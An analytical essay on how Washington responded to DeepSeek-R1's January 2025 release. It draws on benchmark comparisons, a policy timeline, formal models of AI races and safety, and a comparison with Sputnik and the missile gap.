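# Washington's reaction to DeepSeek-R1: does a rival catching up in AI calm or alarm American leaders?

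## What DeepSeek released in January 2025 and the question it raised

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a large language model that anyone could download for free. On tests of mathematics and programming it roughly matched o1, the best reasoning model that the American company OpenAI then offered to developers, and DeepSeek charged about one twenty-seventh of o1's price. A week later American technology shares fell sharply, and President Donald Trump, who had taken office on the day of the release, was talking about DeepSeek. Yasir Atalan wrote in *DeepSeek’s Latest Breakthrough Is Redefining AI Race*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, that the conventional wisdom until then had been that the United States held a decisive advantage in the most advanced models.

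That makes the episode a test case for an old disagreement about how catch-up affects a race. Catch-up means that a trailing competitor closes most of the gap in AI capability with the leader. Some people expect it to lower the stakes, because nobody can then hope for a decisive lead. Others expect the leader to see a threat and escalate, meaning that it takes a costly step to slow the rival or speed up its own side. In January 2025 Washington had to respond to something close to parity, meaning rough equality between the best American and the best Chinese models.

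### The company and its two models

DeepSeek is based in Hangzhou, in eastern China, and grew out of High-Flyer, a hedge fund that uses AI to pick investments. Liang Wenfeng founded both. In 2023 the fund announced a new research group to pursue artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that outdoes people at most economically valuable work, and that group became DeepSeek. Baptista reports in *High-Flyer, the AI quant fund behind China’s DeepSeek* (Reuters) that the fund had already put a cluster of 1,100 Nvidia A100 chips into operation in 2020 and finished a second cluster of about 10,000 in 2021.

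Those dates matter because of export controls, the US rules that restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. Washington banned exports of the A100 to China in September 2022, after High-Flyer had its clusters running. The rules still hurt DeepSeek, and Liang said in July 2024 that the company's problem had never been money but "the embargo on high-end chips".

In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a general-purpose chat model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) finds that it performs about as well as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, general-purpose models from the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but uses only 37 billion of them to process each word or part of a word, which reduces the computation needed to run it. The report puts the cost of the training run at $5.576 million, excluding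 earlier research and experiments.

R1 is V3 with further training that turned it into a reasoning model, one that writes out a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. *DeepSeek-R1* (Guo, Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the method. A first version, R1-Zero, made sixteen attempts at each question. A program rewarded correct final answers, and training made the model more likely to repeat what it had done in the attempts that scored above the group's average. This training included no examples of how to reason. R1-Zero's score on AIME, an American mathematics contest for high-school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. Its output mixed English and Chinese and was hard to read, so the researchers added examples of readable reasoning and further rounds of training to produce R1.

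DeepSeek published R1 as an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters and run them. It kept the training data private. The licence allows commercial use with almost no conditions, and nobody can recall a model once copies are on thousands of machines.

The same release included six smaller models that DeepSeek had made by distillation, which is training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. On 29 January OpenAI suggested that DeepSeek had improperly distilled OpenAI's models.

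### How close, and how cheap

DeepSeek (2025) described R1 in its release note as "on par with OpenAI-o1". Its researchers published these scores for both models, in percent except for Codeforces, which uses a chess-style rating. The o1 scores are for the version of 17 December 2024.

| Test | Subject | R1 | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | contest mathematics | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| MATH-500 | contest mathematics | 97.3 | 96.4 |
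| LiveCodeBench | programming problems | 65.9 | 63.4 |
| Codeforces | programming contests | 2029 | 2061 |
| SWE-bench Verified | real software faults | 49.2 | 48.9 |
| Aider-Polyglot | practical code editing | 53.3 | 61.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | graduate-level science | 71.5 | 75.7 |
| MMLU | general academic knowledge | 90.8 | 91.8 |
| DROP | reasoning about a text | 92.2 | 90.2 |
| SimpleQA | obscure facts | 30.1 | 47.0 |

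Each model leads on five of the ten. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, counted o1 ahead on six of eleven, but it counted Codeforces twice, once as a rating and once as a percentile. The o1 figures come from OpenAI's own reports, since the DeepSeek team had trouble reaching OpenAI's service from mainland China. Epoch AI's analyst also made the fair point that companies choose which scores to publish about their own models, so o1 was probably a little better overall. R1's much lower score on SimpleQA, which tests factual knowledge, supports that conclusion.

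Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one, provided some evidence from outside the company. On 24 January, R1 shared first place there with o1 and a Google model once the site corrected for the length and formatting of answers.

The price gap was far larger than any gap in the scores. DeepSeek charged $2.19 per million output tokens (a token is a fragment of a word). OpenAI charged $60 for o1-preview, the early version of o1, according to the Bank of Italy economist Marco Taboga in *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026). OpenAI's *o1* page lists the same price for the full model. Even GPT-4o, which did not reason at length, cost $10. Epoch AI's analyst attributed most of the difference to OpenAI's profit margin rather than to any great efficiency in R1, though buyers did not need to care about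 the reason. Because the weights were public, as Taboga points out, any firm could rent chips and serve R1 itself, so the cost of the hardware set a ceiling on the price.

### From the release to early February

DeepSeek released R1 on a Monday, but share prices reacted mainly between that Friday and the next Monday, after download figures and outside analyses had spread.

- 20 January: DeepSeek released R1. On the same day Moonshot AI, another Chinese laboratory, released Kimi k1.5 and reported reasoning scores in the same range.
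- 21 January: Trump presented Stargate, a $500 billion plan by private companies to build AI data centres. The transcript is in The American Presidency Project's *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters* (2025).
- 27 January: DeepSeek's app had reached the top of Apple's American download chart, and Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, lost 17 percent of its market value. Trump told House Republicans in Florida that R1 should be a "wake-up call for our industries" and might be a positive development, The Hill reported. On the same day House Speaker Mike Johnson attacked China over AI, according to Axios' *Johnson bashes China on AI, Trump calls DeepSeek development "positive"* (2025).
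- 28 January: The White House press secretary, Karoline Leavitt, said that the National Security Council was looking into DeepSeek.
- 29 January: OpenAI made its distillation complaint. Senator Josh Hawley introduced the first bill, which sought to cut American AI development off from China.
- 30 January: The law firm Mintz (2025) reported that John Moolenaar, the Republican chair of the House Select Committee on China, wanted stronger export controls.
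- Early February: A reporter asked Trump whether DeepSeek was a national security threat. Trump said no and called it "a very good development", in an exchange that the Internet Governance Project (2025), a research group at Georgia Tech, published. By 7 February two House members had a bill to keep DeepSeek off government devices.

Much of American AI policy was already changing before the sell-off. Joe Biden's administration had tightened export controls just before it left office, with a "diffusion rule" that capped the number of advanced chips most countries could buy. Trump had already rescinded Biden's executive order on AI safety and ordered a new national AI plan within six months. Stargate was announced six days before the sell-off. None of this can count as a response to R1, even where officials later connected the two. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, immediately presented R1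 as proof that Trump had been right to scrap Biden's rules (Meyer, *Trump seemed blindsided by the sudden rise of Chinese AI service DeepSeek*, Fortune, 2025).

A policy announced after R1's release was not necessarily a response to it. On 27 January, the day of the crash, Trump threatened tariffs of up to 100 percent on Taiwanese chips. He wanted to bring chip factories to the United States, an aim much older than R1, and the tariffs would have made American data centres more expensive.

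### Three readings and their signs

Did American leaders treat a rival catching up in AI as lowering the stakes or as a threat? Much of what they said in the first week fits neither answer, so a third is needed.

A rival catching up could calm leaders by lowering the stakes, since no side could then expect a decisive or lasting lead. Froman's *DeepSeek* (2025) collects responses from experts at the Council on Foreign Relations, an American foreign-policy institute. One of them, Michael Horowitz, wrote that first-mover advantages in this generation of models "may be limited". But accepting this does not necessarily make a person calm, since they may still want to develop AI faster.

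On the alarmed reading, a rival catching up is a threat that calls for restrictions, more spending or a faster race. Moolenaar's demand for tighter controls fits this reading. On the competitive reading, it is a commercial challenge that American companies should meet with better or cheaper products while the government leaves the rival alone. Trump's "wake-up call" and Sacks's remark that the race would be "very competitive" both sound like this. Atalan's advice at CSIS to take a long view, support open-source development and avoid retaliation by default leans the same way, though Atalan also asked for better enforcement of the chip rules.

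Words cost little, so the signs have to include things that governments pay for.

| | Calm | Competitive | Alarmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Neither side can win outright, so the race matters less | American firms must do better; cheaper methods are welcome | The model endangers national security |
| Law | Restrictions stay as they are or loosen | Fewer burdens on American developers | Tighter export controls, bans on Chinese models, limits on joint research |
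| Spending | No new public effort; some plans shrink | Companies invest for profit | Government pays for a faster race and names China as the reason |
| Negotiation | Washington offers talks on mutual limits | Little interest either way | Washington refuses talks until it has restored its lead |

The law row is the clearest, because an export control has a stated target and costs American sellers money. Spending is harder to interpret, because a data centre's owner may have built it out of fear of China or to win customers, and only the stated reason and the source of the money help to tell which. Negotiation can also mislead, since a government may want talks whether it is calm or frightened.

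R1 complicates the question because it showed both that a Chinese model had come close to the best American ones and that good models could be cheap. Trump mostly welcomed the lower cost, telling the House Republicans that "you'll spend less" and, with luck, get the same solution. A president could say that about a cheap American model, and it leaves open whether a Chinese peer makes the race less worth winning. The remark therefore counts as competitive, even though it sounds relaxed.

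### Two limits of the test

Governments may restrict a Chinese app for reasons unrelated to parity in AI. *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (Mercer, Spillard and Martin, 2025), from Britain's Alan Turing Institute, reports two such cases from early February. The US Navy had barred its people from using DeepSeek on "security and ethical" grounds, and Italy, which had no lead in AI to defend, had blocked the app nationwide while its privacy regulator investigated how the company handled personal data. DeepSeek had also suffered a data breach that let researchers read more than a million chat records in plain text, a security concern regardless of how capable the model was. When Congress voted in 2024 to force a sale or ban of the video app TikTok, the complaint was about data and influence.

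The scope of a rule gives some indication of whether worry about data or fear of parity motivated it. The app sends users' words to a Chinese company, but running the downloaded weights on one's own computer does not. A ban on the app on government phones therefore fits the worry about data and is little evidence of how leaders view a rival catching up. Fear of parity becomes a more likely reason for a rule against the weights themselves, or against selling the chips that could train a successor, because the worry about data doesn't justify such a rule.

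The harder limit is that this is a single episode, so we can't observe how Washington would have acted in February 2025 without R1. The administration was a week old when the shares fell and would have written an AI policy in any case. Ed Mills, an analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, predicted on 27 January that DeepSeek's success would push the government toward more support for American AI. Even if that support then grew, Stargate suggests it might have grown anyway.

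The leaders may not have been reacting to parity. V3 had matched GPT-4o a month earlier, and Epoch AI's analyst observed that DeepSeek had developed most of the ingredients of R1 gradually during 2024. The model did not improve between 20 and 27 January, but by the end of that week millions of people had installed the app and investors had lost a great deal of money, and either could have prompted politicians to speak. A later model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, also came close to the best American models when it was released in July 2026, but it cost $15 per million output tokens, which is within the normal range for leading models. Because its price was mostly not a surprise, the response to K3 shows somewhat more clearly how Washington reacts when a rival catches up.

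## What theories of races predict when a rival catches up

Researchers were modelling technology races long before R1. In several of the best-known models, a smaller gap between rivals makes the race more intense, and catching up calms it only if something else changes too, usually how much the winner gains.

### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI, in which each team can go faster by skimping on precautions. The two-team version of the model has four components.

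- Capability, c, is how well a team would do in the race if it took no precautions.
- Safety, s, runs from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (full precautions). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the higher score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- Enmity, e, is how much a team minds the other winning. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and the other team's success at 1 − e. At e = 0 it does not care who wins. At e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.
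- The lead, D, is the leader's capability minus the follower's.

Suppose that each team knows the other's capability and the leader chooses safety s. If the follower lets the leader win, it can expect (1 − e)s. To win instead, it needs the higher score, and because it starts D behind, it must set its own safety below s − D. Winning that way is worth slightly less than s − D. The follower therefore has no reason to undercut the leader as long as

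(1 − e)s ≥ s − D, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

The leader wants as much safety as it can afford while still winning. Above D/e the follower would undercut it, so it chooses

s = min(1, D/e).

Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, also derive the follower's safety, which is (1 − e) times the leader's. This makes the two scores equal whenever D is smaller than e. The leader only just wins, and would lose if it took any more precautions.

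| Lead D | Enmity e | Leader's safety | Follower's safety | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 90% |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 80% |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 50% |

At full enmity, the follower drops every precaution, and the leader's level of safety can be no higher than its lead. If the lead shrinks from 0.5 to 0.1 and enmity stays the same, the chance of disaster rises from 50 to 90 percent. If catch-up also cuts enmity from 1 to 0.2, the risk falls back to 50 percent. Catch-up therefore has a calming effect only if it reduces enmity by at least as large a factor as it reduces the lead.

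"Enmity" is a slightly misleading name, because e measures the difference between winning and losing. Two governments that detest each other could have a low e if second place were nearly as good as first. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, show this by letting competitors promise part of the winner's prize to good causes. If competitors value those causes as much as their own winnings, promising half the prize halves e, even if they remain just as hostile to each other. Horowitz's doubt about first-mover advantages is a doubt that e is large, and it's the most plausible argument for the calm reading.

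Capability is fixed in this model, so it has no export controls, but the payoffs show how much they would help the leader. The leader's expected payoff is D/e as long as its lead, D, is below the level of enmity, e. At full enmity, widening the lead from 0.1 to 0.2 therefore doubles the leader's expected payoff. Once D reaches e, a wider lead adds nothing. The leader therefore gains from holding its rival back only when the rival has come close, which closely matches the alarmed reading. The follower also gains whenever e is below 1, because a wider lead lets the leader take more precautions, though Beijing seems unlikely to accept this as an argument for chip controls.

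### Luck, secrecy and what each side knows

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the team with the higher score always wins, which is a strong assumption about research. This assumption leads to an absurd result at exact parity, where D is zero and both teams abandon all precautions even if they hardly mind losing.

Emery-Xu and colleagues add luck to the race. In their model, the chance of winning depends on the gap in performance (capability minus safety) and on how decisive the race is, which they call m. A state that is 0.1 ahead in performance wins about 52 percent of the time when m is 1, 65 percent when m is 6, and nearly always when m is 60. When m is low, cutting corners on safety does little to improve a state's chance of winning, so even level rivals keep most of their precautions. This is another possible reason for leaders to stay calm when a rival catches up. They could think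 that coming first is enormously valuable and still believe that a small lead does little to secure it.

The atomic bomb shows how beliefs about m can change. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in rival countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942 the range had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb, and it greatly increased spending. If more chips reliably produce better models, an AI race looks more like the bomb race in 1942 than in 1939 or 1940.

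The paper mainly studies what happens when states learn each other's capabilities. They may discover that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety to win. On average, public knowledge makes the race safer than secrecy does, unless the race is very decisive, which means m above 6 in the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot.

R1 was a very public demonstration because its weights were openly available. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the Soviet launch of Sputnik as a case where a small gap became public and set off a race. Their contrasting case is South Africa, which secretly assembled its first nuclear weapon in 1979 and had built five more by 1990 without prompting its rivals to build their own. They also point to the many states that publicly accept being far behind in nuclear weapons and don't try to catch up. These cases make it more plausible that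 revealing a small gap can set off a race, but they don't test the model because Emery-Xu and colleagues chose them to illustrate it.

### Why level competitors work hardest

Catch-up may also change how hard competitors try, even when nobody fears a disaster. Suppose a firm one step ahead of its only rival earns 10 and the rival earns nothing. If the two are level and compete hard, each earns 1. A level firm then has far more reason to spend on research than a follower does, because it gains 9 by getting ahead, while a follower gains only 1 by drawing level.

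This is a simplified version of the model by Aghion, Bloom and colleagues (2005), in *Competition and Innovation*. They call the level firms' motive the "escape-competition effect". It depends on level firms competing. If they colluded and earned 5 each, getting ahead and catching up would each add 5. A leader does no research in this model, because whenever it takes another step, its rival automatically copies its previous technology. That's too strong for AI companies, but the model is still useful here because it shows how a rival catching up gives a comfortable leader a reason to do more research.

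Their formulas also give the research effort of a firm that has fallen behind. If an innovation doubles productivity and followers never catch up without doing research, this effort drops from 0.52 to 0.41 as level firms go from full collusion to full competition, because drawing level then earns the follower so little. The level firms' own effort rises from 0.71 to 1. Aghion and colleagues checked the theory against the patents of 311 firms listed in London between 1973 and 1994 and found that industries in which firms were technologically closer produced more innovation at any given degree of competition.

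DeepSeek met both conditions, with a model close to the leaders and a price that made competition between equals fierce. The theory predicts that American companies would respond by working harder, even without fear of China or help from Washington. If the theory is right, a rise in private AI spending after R1 is poor evidence of alarm.

A follower that is far enough behind may give up. One that still has a chance is more worrying. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that if rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, the follower leaves a risky technology alone unless it catches up. But a capable follower in a very hostile race will gamble on unsafe technology to get ahead, and catching up then reduces the danger to both sides. This is the best formal support for the view that parity can be calming, but it concerns the follower's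 behaviour, so it applies more to Beijing than to Washington. It also suggests a drawback of export controls, which could keep a capable rival just far enough behind to make gambling attractive.

There is a little experimental evidence on this. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, had 338 people play a race in pairs. In each round a player chose a safe move of 1 step or an unsafe move of 1.5 steps, which paid more immediately but raised the player's own risk of a setback. Players who were behind chose the unsafe move more often than players who were ahead. The researchers had not planned to test this, and their two planned hypotheses, about the level of risk and players' attitudes to it, failed. The estimated effect of being ahead also lost statistical significance when they left players' first-round choices out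 of the analysis.

A more robust result was that people tended to play unsafe after seeing their opponent do so. If governments behave at all like this, a rival's visible risk-taking may do more to provoke escalation than the size of the gap between the two sides.

### When parity can lead to restraint

Models from 2025 and 2026 focus more on whether competitors that have drawn level could agree to slow down. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two firms that can change speed at any moment while safety research advances at its own steady pace. When the more advanced firm gets ahead of that research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits.

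When the firms are level, their behavior depends on the hazard, the rate at which disaster threatens. Let α be how strongly a firm's own progress raises its profit, β how strongly its rival's progress lowers it, and g the speed of safety research as a share of the firms' top speed. If the hazard is below (1 − g)(α − β), the firms cannot sustain restraint, and they race. If it is above (1 − g)α, they cannot sustain unconditional racing, but they can keep pace with safety research. Between these thresholds, they can sustain either, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

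With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, the limits are 0.5 and 1. Fudenberg and Koh work through a case with a hazard of 0.9, in which one firm has a small lead. If the leader expects mutual restraint later, it deliberately slows down and lets its rival catch up as a step toward that restraint. If it expects the rival to race forever, slowing down until the rival draws level is worth 0.3396 to it and racing at once is worth 0.3448, so it races. This tiny difference determines whether the outcome is safe or dangerous. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

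*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models governments choosing whether to race toward superintelligence or pause. When the two sides are near parity, both race unless they think losing control of AI would be harmful enough. A smaller advantage for the winner lowers that threshold of harm and makes a joint pause easier to sustain. As in the older model, parity calms a race if the prize shrinks or the shared danger looks large.

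In some models, a large shared danger does not slow a race. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), players who fear coming second race "regardless of how large the catastrophe is". A catastrophe would hurt both sides whoever caused it, so it does not affect the choice between moving first and being beaten. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) similarly finds that with enough competitors, firms keep racing even when they expect success to do them more harm than good. Theories disagree about whether one side's restraint changes what the other does. A government gains a great deal of safety by holding back if its rival would stop too, but little if it expects the rival to build the dangerous system anyway.

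DeepSeek's arrival also added a serious competitor to the race. Armstrong and colleagues model a race in which each team considers a rival's win as bad as a disaster, and all teams know one another's capabilities, which are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average chance of disaster in that case is 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that as the number of firms grows, an industry shifts resources from safety to speed.

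Openness could instead slow the race. In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) considers what would happen if every laboratory published its discoveries immediately. Nobody could get ahead, so each laboratory would choose the pace that suits them all. In Gan's illustrative numbers, three competing laboratories take 18 months to go from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that outdoes the best human experts, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. At the common pace, they take 69 months and the chance is 6 percent. R1's release fell far short of full openness, because DeepSeek's American competitors kept most of their research private. Gan's model also leaves out foreign rivals, who were the central issue in January 2025.

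Rivals who are nearly level may have trouble arranging restraint even if they want it. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) defines "catch-up time" as the number of months a leader could pause, starting now, and still stay ahead. Near parity, catch-up time is close to zero, so the leader cannot pause alone without losing its lead. In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) describe a bargain in which the follower gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. They find that when the rewards for being ahead are high, rivals can avoid a race only at certain sizes of gap between them. A leader who is barely ahead would probably have little to trade.

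### Balance of power, power transition and the security dilemma

Theories of international relations give reasons to expect both calm and alarm. Most of the reasons to expect calm come from balance-of-power theory, in which states fear domination by the strongest state, so rough equality can reassure them. If American and Chinese models stay close in capability, no breakthrough gives either country lasting control over the other, and neither gains as much by being first. In the race model, this corresponds to a lower e.

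Power transition theory, which the political scientist A. F. K. Organski set out in 1958, predicts the opposite. It holds that the danger is greatest when a dissatisfied challenger catches up with the dominant state, because the challenger can now hope to win and the dominant state can see that it is losing its position. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a related argument by James Fearon that a state may attack to stop a rival from developing a technology that would shift power between them. Export controls are a much milder way to act on the same motive. After R1, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, defended them partly as a way to avoid a world with two AI powers.

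These theories contradict each other less than they seem to. Balance-of-power theory is reassuring for states that are level and expect to stay level, while power transition theory describes a state that is level now but expects to fall behind. American officials could therefore agree that R1 was about as good as o1 and still disagree about how worrying that was. Those who thought China would keep gaining had much more reason for alarm than those who expected the lead to change hands every few months.

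The security dilemma can cause escalation even when neither side wants to dominate. One state acts to protect itself, the other feels less safe and responds, and the first takes the response as proof that it was right to worry. Robert Jervis, who did much to develop the idea, argued that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell defensive preparations from offensive ones. AI meets the second condition, because a bank and an army can use the same chips and models. *Don't Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* applies the point to AI strategy: "What one considers reasonable hedging appears to others as aggression."

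Catch-up could start this cycle without hostile intent, since a Chinese company that releases a good chatbot also shows what its government could use. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) uses the same interaction to challenge an assumption that advocates of a race often make, that racing is the best choice whatever the opponent does. Racing makes the opponent more likely to race too, so it helps create part of the threat used to justify it.

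### Predictions about Washington

The theories give four kinds of prediction that can be compared with what Americans did after R1.

- Speech: A calm official need not say that the race matters less, and could argue instead that a small lead settles little. Statements that China has caught up cannot separate the readings, because all of them start from that fact. Statements about where the trend is heading are more useful, since an official who expects China to pull ahead has more reason for alarm.
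- Effort: Both the competitive and the alarmed reading predict more spending by American companies. Cuts by companies or agencies that no longer thought first place worth the cost would be strong evidence for the calm reading, because almost nothing else here predicts them.
- Restrictions: A leader with a high e and a shrinking lead gains from holding its rival back, so chip controls should tighten after catch-up unless being first has lost much of its value. Officials who have grown used to parity should react less to the next strong Chinese model, and officials who see China on its way past them should react more.
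- Negotiation: Parity should lead to talks on mutual limits mainly when leaders also believe that AI threatens both countries and that the other side would keep to a deal. An offer of talks that came with warnings about a shared disaster would fit the models of restraint. Without such warnings, trade or ordinary diplomacy would be a likelier explanation.

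## The Sputnik comparison: what happened in 1957 and how well it fits

On Sunday 26 January 2025 the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen posted that R1 was "AI's Sputnik moment". Fortune reported the post before Wall Street opened the next morning (Hetzner, 2025, *Marc Andreessen warns Chinese ChatGPT rival DeepSeek is ‘AI’s Sputnik moment’*), and Chuck Schumer repeated the phrase in the Senate that day (Schumer, 2025, *Artificial Intelligence*). By Thursday the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute, had used it as the title of a policy brief (FDD, 2025, *‘AI’s Sputnik Moment’*).

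The phrase "Sputnik moment" was already in use. Adam Thierer (2025), in *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer*, recalled telling Congress ten months earlier that America was lucky not to be facing a Chinese "Sputnik moment" in AI yet. CSIS's *Bad Idea* criticizes pundits for declaring one every few years, usually without understanding the original.

Much of the popular account of Sputnik is wrong, including the claim that the Soviets were ahead. In that account, a complacent America fell behind, panicked, and then spent heavily to reach the Moon. If R1 was the same kind of event, the account would lead us to expect alarm and escalation.

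### From the satellite to NASA

The Soviet Union put Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, into orbit on 4 October 1957. It was a harmless 184-pound metal ball that sent out radio signals. But its rocket was the same type that the Soviets had flown in August as an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), according to RealClearHistory's *Blame Bad Numbers for ICBM Scare* (2021). A country that could put a satellite into orbit could perhaps hit an American city with a nuclear warhead.

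The government was less surprised than the public. The CIA had estimated that the Soviet Union would probably put a satellite in orbit by the end of 1957, and the United States was not far behind. *Sputnik and the Race for Space* (2024), a chapter in a history of Dwight Eisenhower's presidency, reports that the deputy defence secretary, Donald Quarles, told the president that the army's Redstone rocket could have orbited a satellite at least a year earlier. Eisenhower had given the satellite job to a slower navy project, partly to keep it from interfering with military missiles.

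Five days after the launch, Eisenhower (1957), in *The President's News Conference*, told reporters that the Soviets had "put one small ball in the air" and that it did not raise his apprehensions, "not one iota". He also admitted that the launch proved they had a very powerful rocket and that he wished his own missile programme were further ahead. In private he had a reason to be pleased, because he wanted spy satellites and no country had protested when Sputnik flew over it. The Russians had "done us a good turn, unintentionally", Quarles remarked in a conversation quoted in a NASA history of the agency's origins.

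Eisenhower was calm because he thought that the United States was stronger overall and that the satellite had little military value. The calm reading of R1 is based on a different idea, that parity would make the contest less important.

His critics were much louder. Senator Stuart Symington called Sputnik proof of "growing Communist superiority" in missiles. Lyndon Johnson, the Senate majority leader, began planning an investigation on the night of the launch, according to one of his aides. Both men were leading candidates for the Democratic presidential nomination in 1960. On 3 November the Soviets launched a second Sputnik, which weighed half a ton and carried a dog. The first American attempt to launch a satellite failed on 6 December, when the rocket exploded just after lift-off on live television. The historian Roger Launius told Scientific American that by then people were concerned,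 "and justifiably so".

The Gaither Committee added to the pressure. Eisenhower had appointed it in April 1957 to study a plan for fallout shelters, but it also called for a first ICBM force of 600 missiles instead of 80, and for $3–5 billion more in defence spending each year for five years. It warned that by 1959 the Soviets might be able to destroy American bombers on the ground. The secret report leaked in December. Eisenhower knew from U-2 spy planes that the Soviets were still testing their missiles and had made no preparations to deploy them, but he refused to say so because that would have exposed the flights. The defence budget rose by about $2 billion, an increase he thought unnecessary.

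Three lasting measures followed in 1958. The Pentagon put its space work under a new Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA). Congress created NASA as a civilian space agency, although Eisenhower had first wanted to leave space to the military. In September he signed the National Defense Education Act, which funded student loans and the teaching of science and languages. Sputnik helped the act through Congress, but before the launch his administration had already decided to shift its education plans toward science and mathematics.

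### Was the public alarmed?

Polls from the time suggest that most of the panic was in Washington. The social psychologist Donald Michael collected the results for a seminar in October 1958, which is recorded in *American Reactions to Crisis* (International Affairs Seminars of Washington, 1958). The Opinion Research Corporation found that 46 percent of its sample thought the United States was at least level with Russia, 36 percent thought it was behind but would catch up, and only 13 percent thought it had fallen dangerously behind. In a Minnesota newspaper's poll, 65 percent believed America could launch its own satellite within 30 days. Michael concluded that any trauma "occurred in Washington and not among the general public", and that officials had judged the public's mood by the newspapers.

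On the other side, American Heritage, a history magazine, cites a Gallup poll in which half of Americans believed the Soviets were ahead. That is consistent with the Opinion Research figures, in which 49 percent thought their country was behind. Most of those people expected it to catch up, so believing that a rival is ahead doesn't necessarily make people afraid.

The historian Robert Divine approved of Eisenhower's restraint but faulted him for failing to convince the country that all was well. Yanek Mieczkowski argues that most Americans never panicked and that "elite voices" in politics and the press generated the crisis, some sincerely and some because they saw a chance to hurt the president. Defence firms and scientists hoping for research money added to the alarm. Eisenhower himself seems to have misjudged the public mood, since he told the National Security Council in November that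 he had information that "fear had pervaded the population".

This means that press talk of panic in 2025 is poor evidence of what voters felt. A calm president also doesn't reliably mean calm policy. Eisenhower thought the Sputnik alarm was overblown but still signed most of the measures it produced, though he kept them smaller than his critics wanted.

### The missile gap

Over the next three years, the fear that Sputnik had raised led politicians to warn of a "missile gap", a large Soviet lead in ICBMs. No such lead existed. *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history by Parkinson and Potter (1975), compares the official forecast of February 1960 with the number of launchers the Soviets turned out to have.

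| Middle of | Intelligence agencies' forecast | Air Force's forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1961 | 140–200 | 185 | 4 |
| 1962 | 250–350 | 385 | 38 |
| 1963 | 350–450 | 640 | 91 |

Analysts had seen the Soviets keep testing their first ICBM and reasonably assumed they would deploy it in large numbers, not knowing that Moscow had decided to build only a few. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, reinforced the mistake by announcing in February 1959 that his factories were mass-producing the missiles, and by June CIA analysts had accepted this as fact. He later told his son that the number hadn't mattered much and that "the important thing was that Americans believed in our power."

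The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* adds that for years the public debate treated estimates of what the Soviets could build as forecasts of what they would build. The Air Force, which wanted more missiles, had the highest forecasts, and John F. Kennedy used them in his 1960 campaign. The United States had a working ICBM in September 1959, four months before the Soviets, and never had fewer ICBMs than they did during the supposed gap.

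The error was expensive, and the spending continued after new intelligence, including satellite photographs, corrected it in 1961. According to Progressive Hub, Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, decided to build 1,200 ICBMs, although his department's analyses suggested that far fewer would deter an attack. Weapons and Warfare reports McNamara as saying in 1967 that the Soviets had few missiles in 1961 but could have built many more, and that Washington was unsure of their intentions.

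So officials can become alarmed after misjudging who is ahead, and stay alarmed after learning of the mistake if they start worrying about what the rival might do next. Likewise, in 2025, proof that R1 was slightly worse than o1 would not have reassured an official worried about DeepSeek's next model.

### How R1 differs from Sputnik

Sputnik came from a government programme whose main aim was to be first. In *Beyond the Headlines on DeepSeek’s Sputnik Moment*, Jimmy Goodrich (2025) describes DeepSeek as a private company with no strong connection to the Chinese state, although its founder met China's premier on the day of R1's release. Based on the timing, FDD called the release an apparently "calculated move" to rattle American confidence during Trump's first week, but Goodrich thought the timing might be a coincidence. Private ownership isn't necessarily reassuring, however. In *DeepSeek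 has created a 21st-century Sputnik moment*, Zakaria argues that it made the episode "in some ways a much bigger deal than Sputnik", because few people in 1957 thought the Soviet economy as a whole was more advanced than America's.

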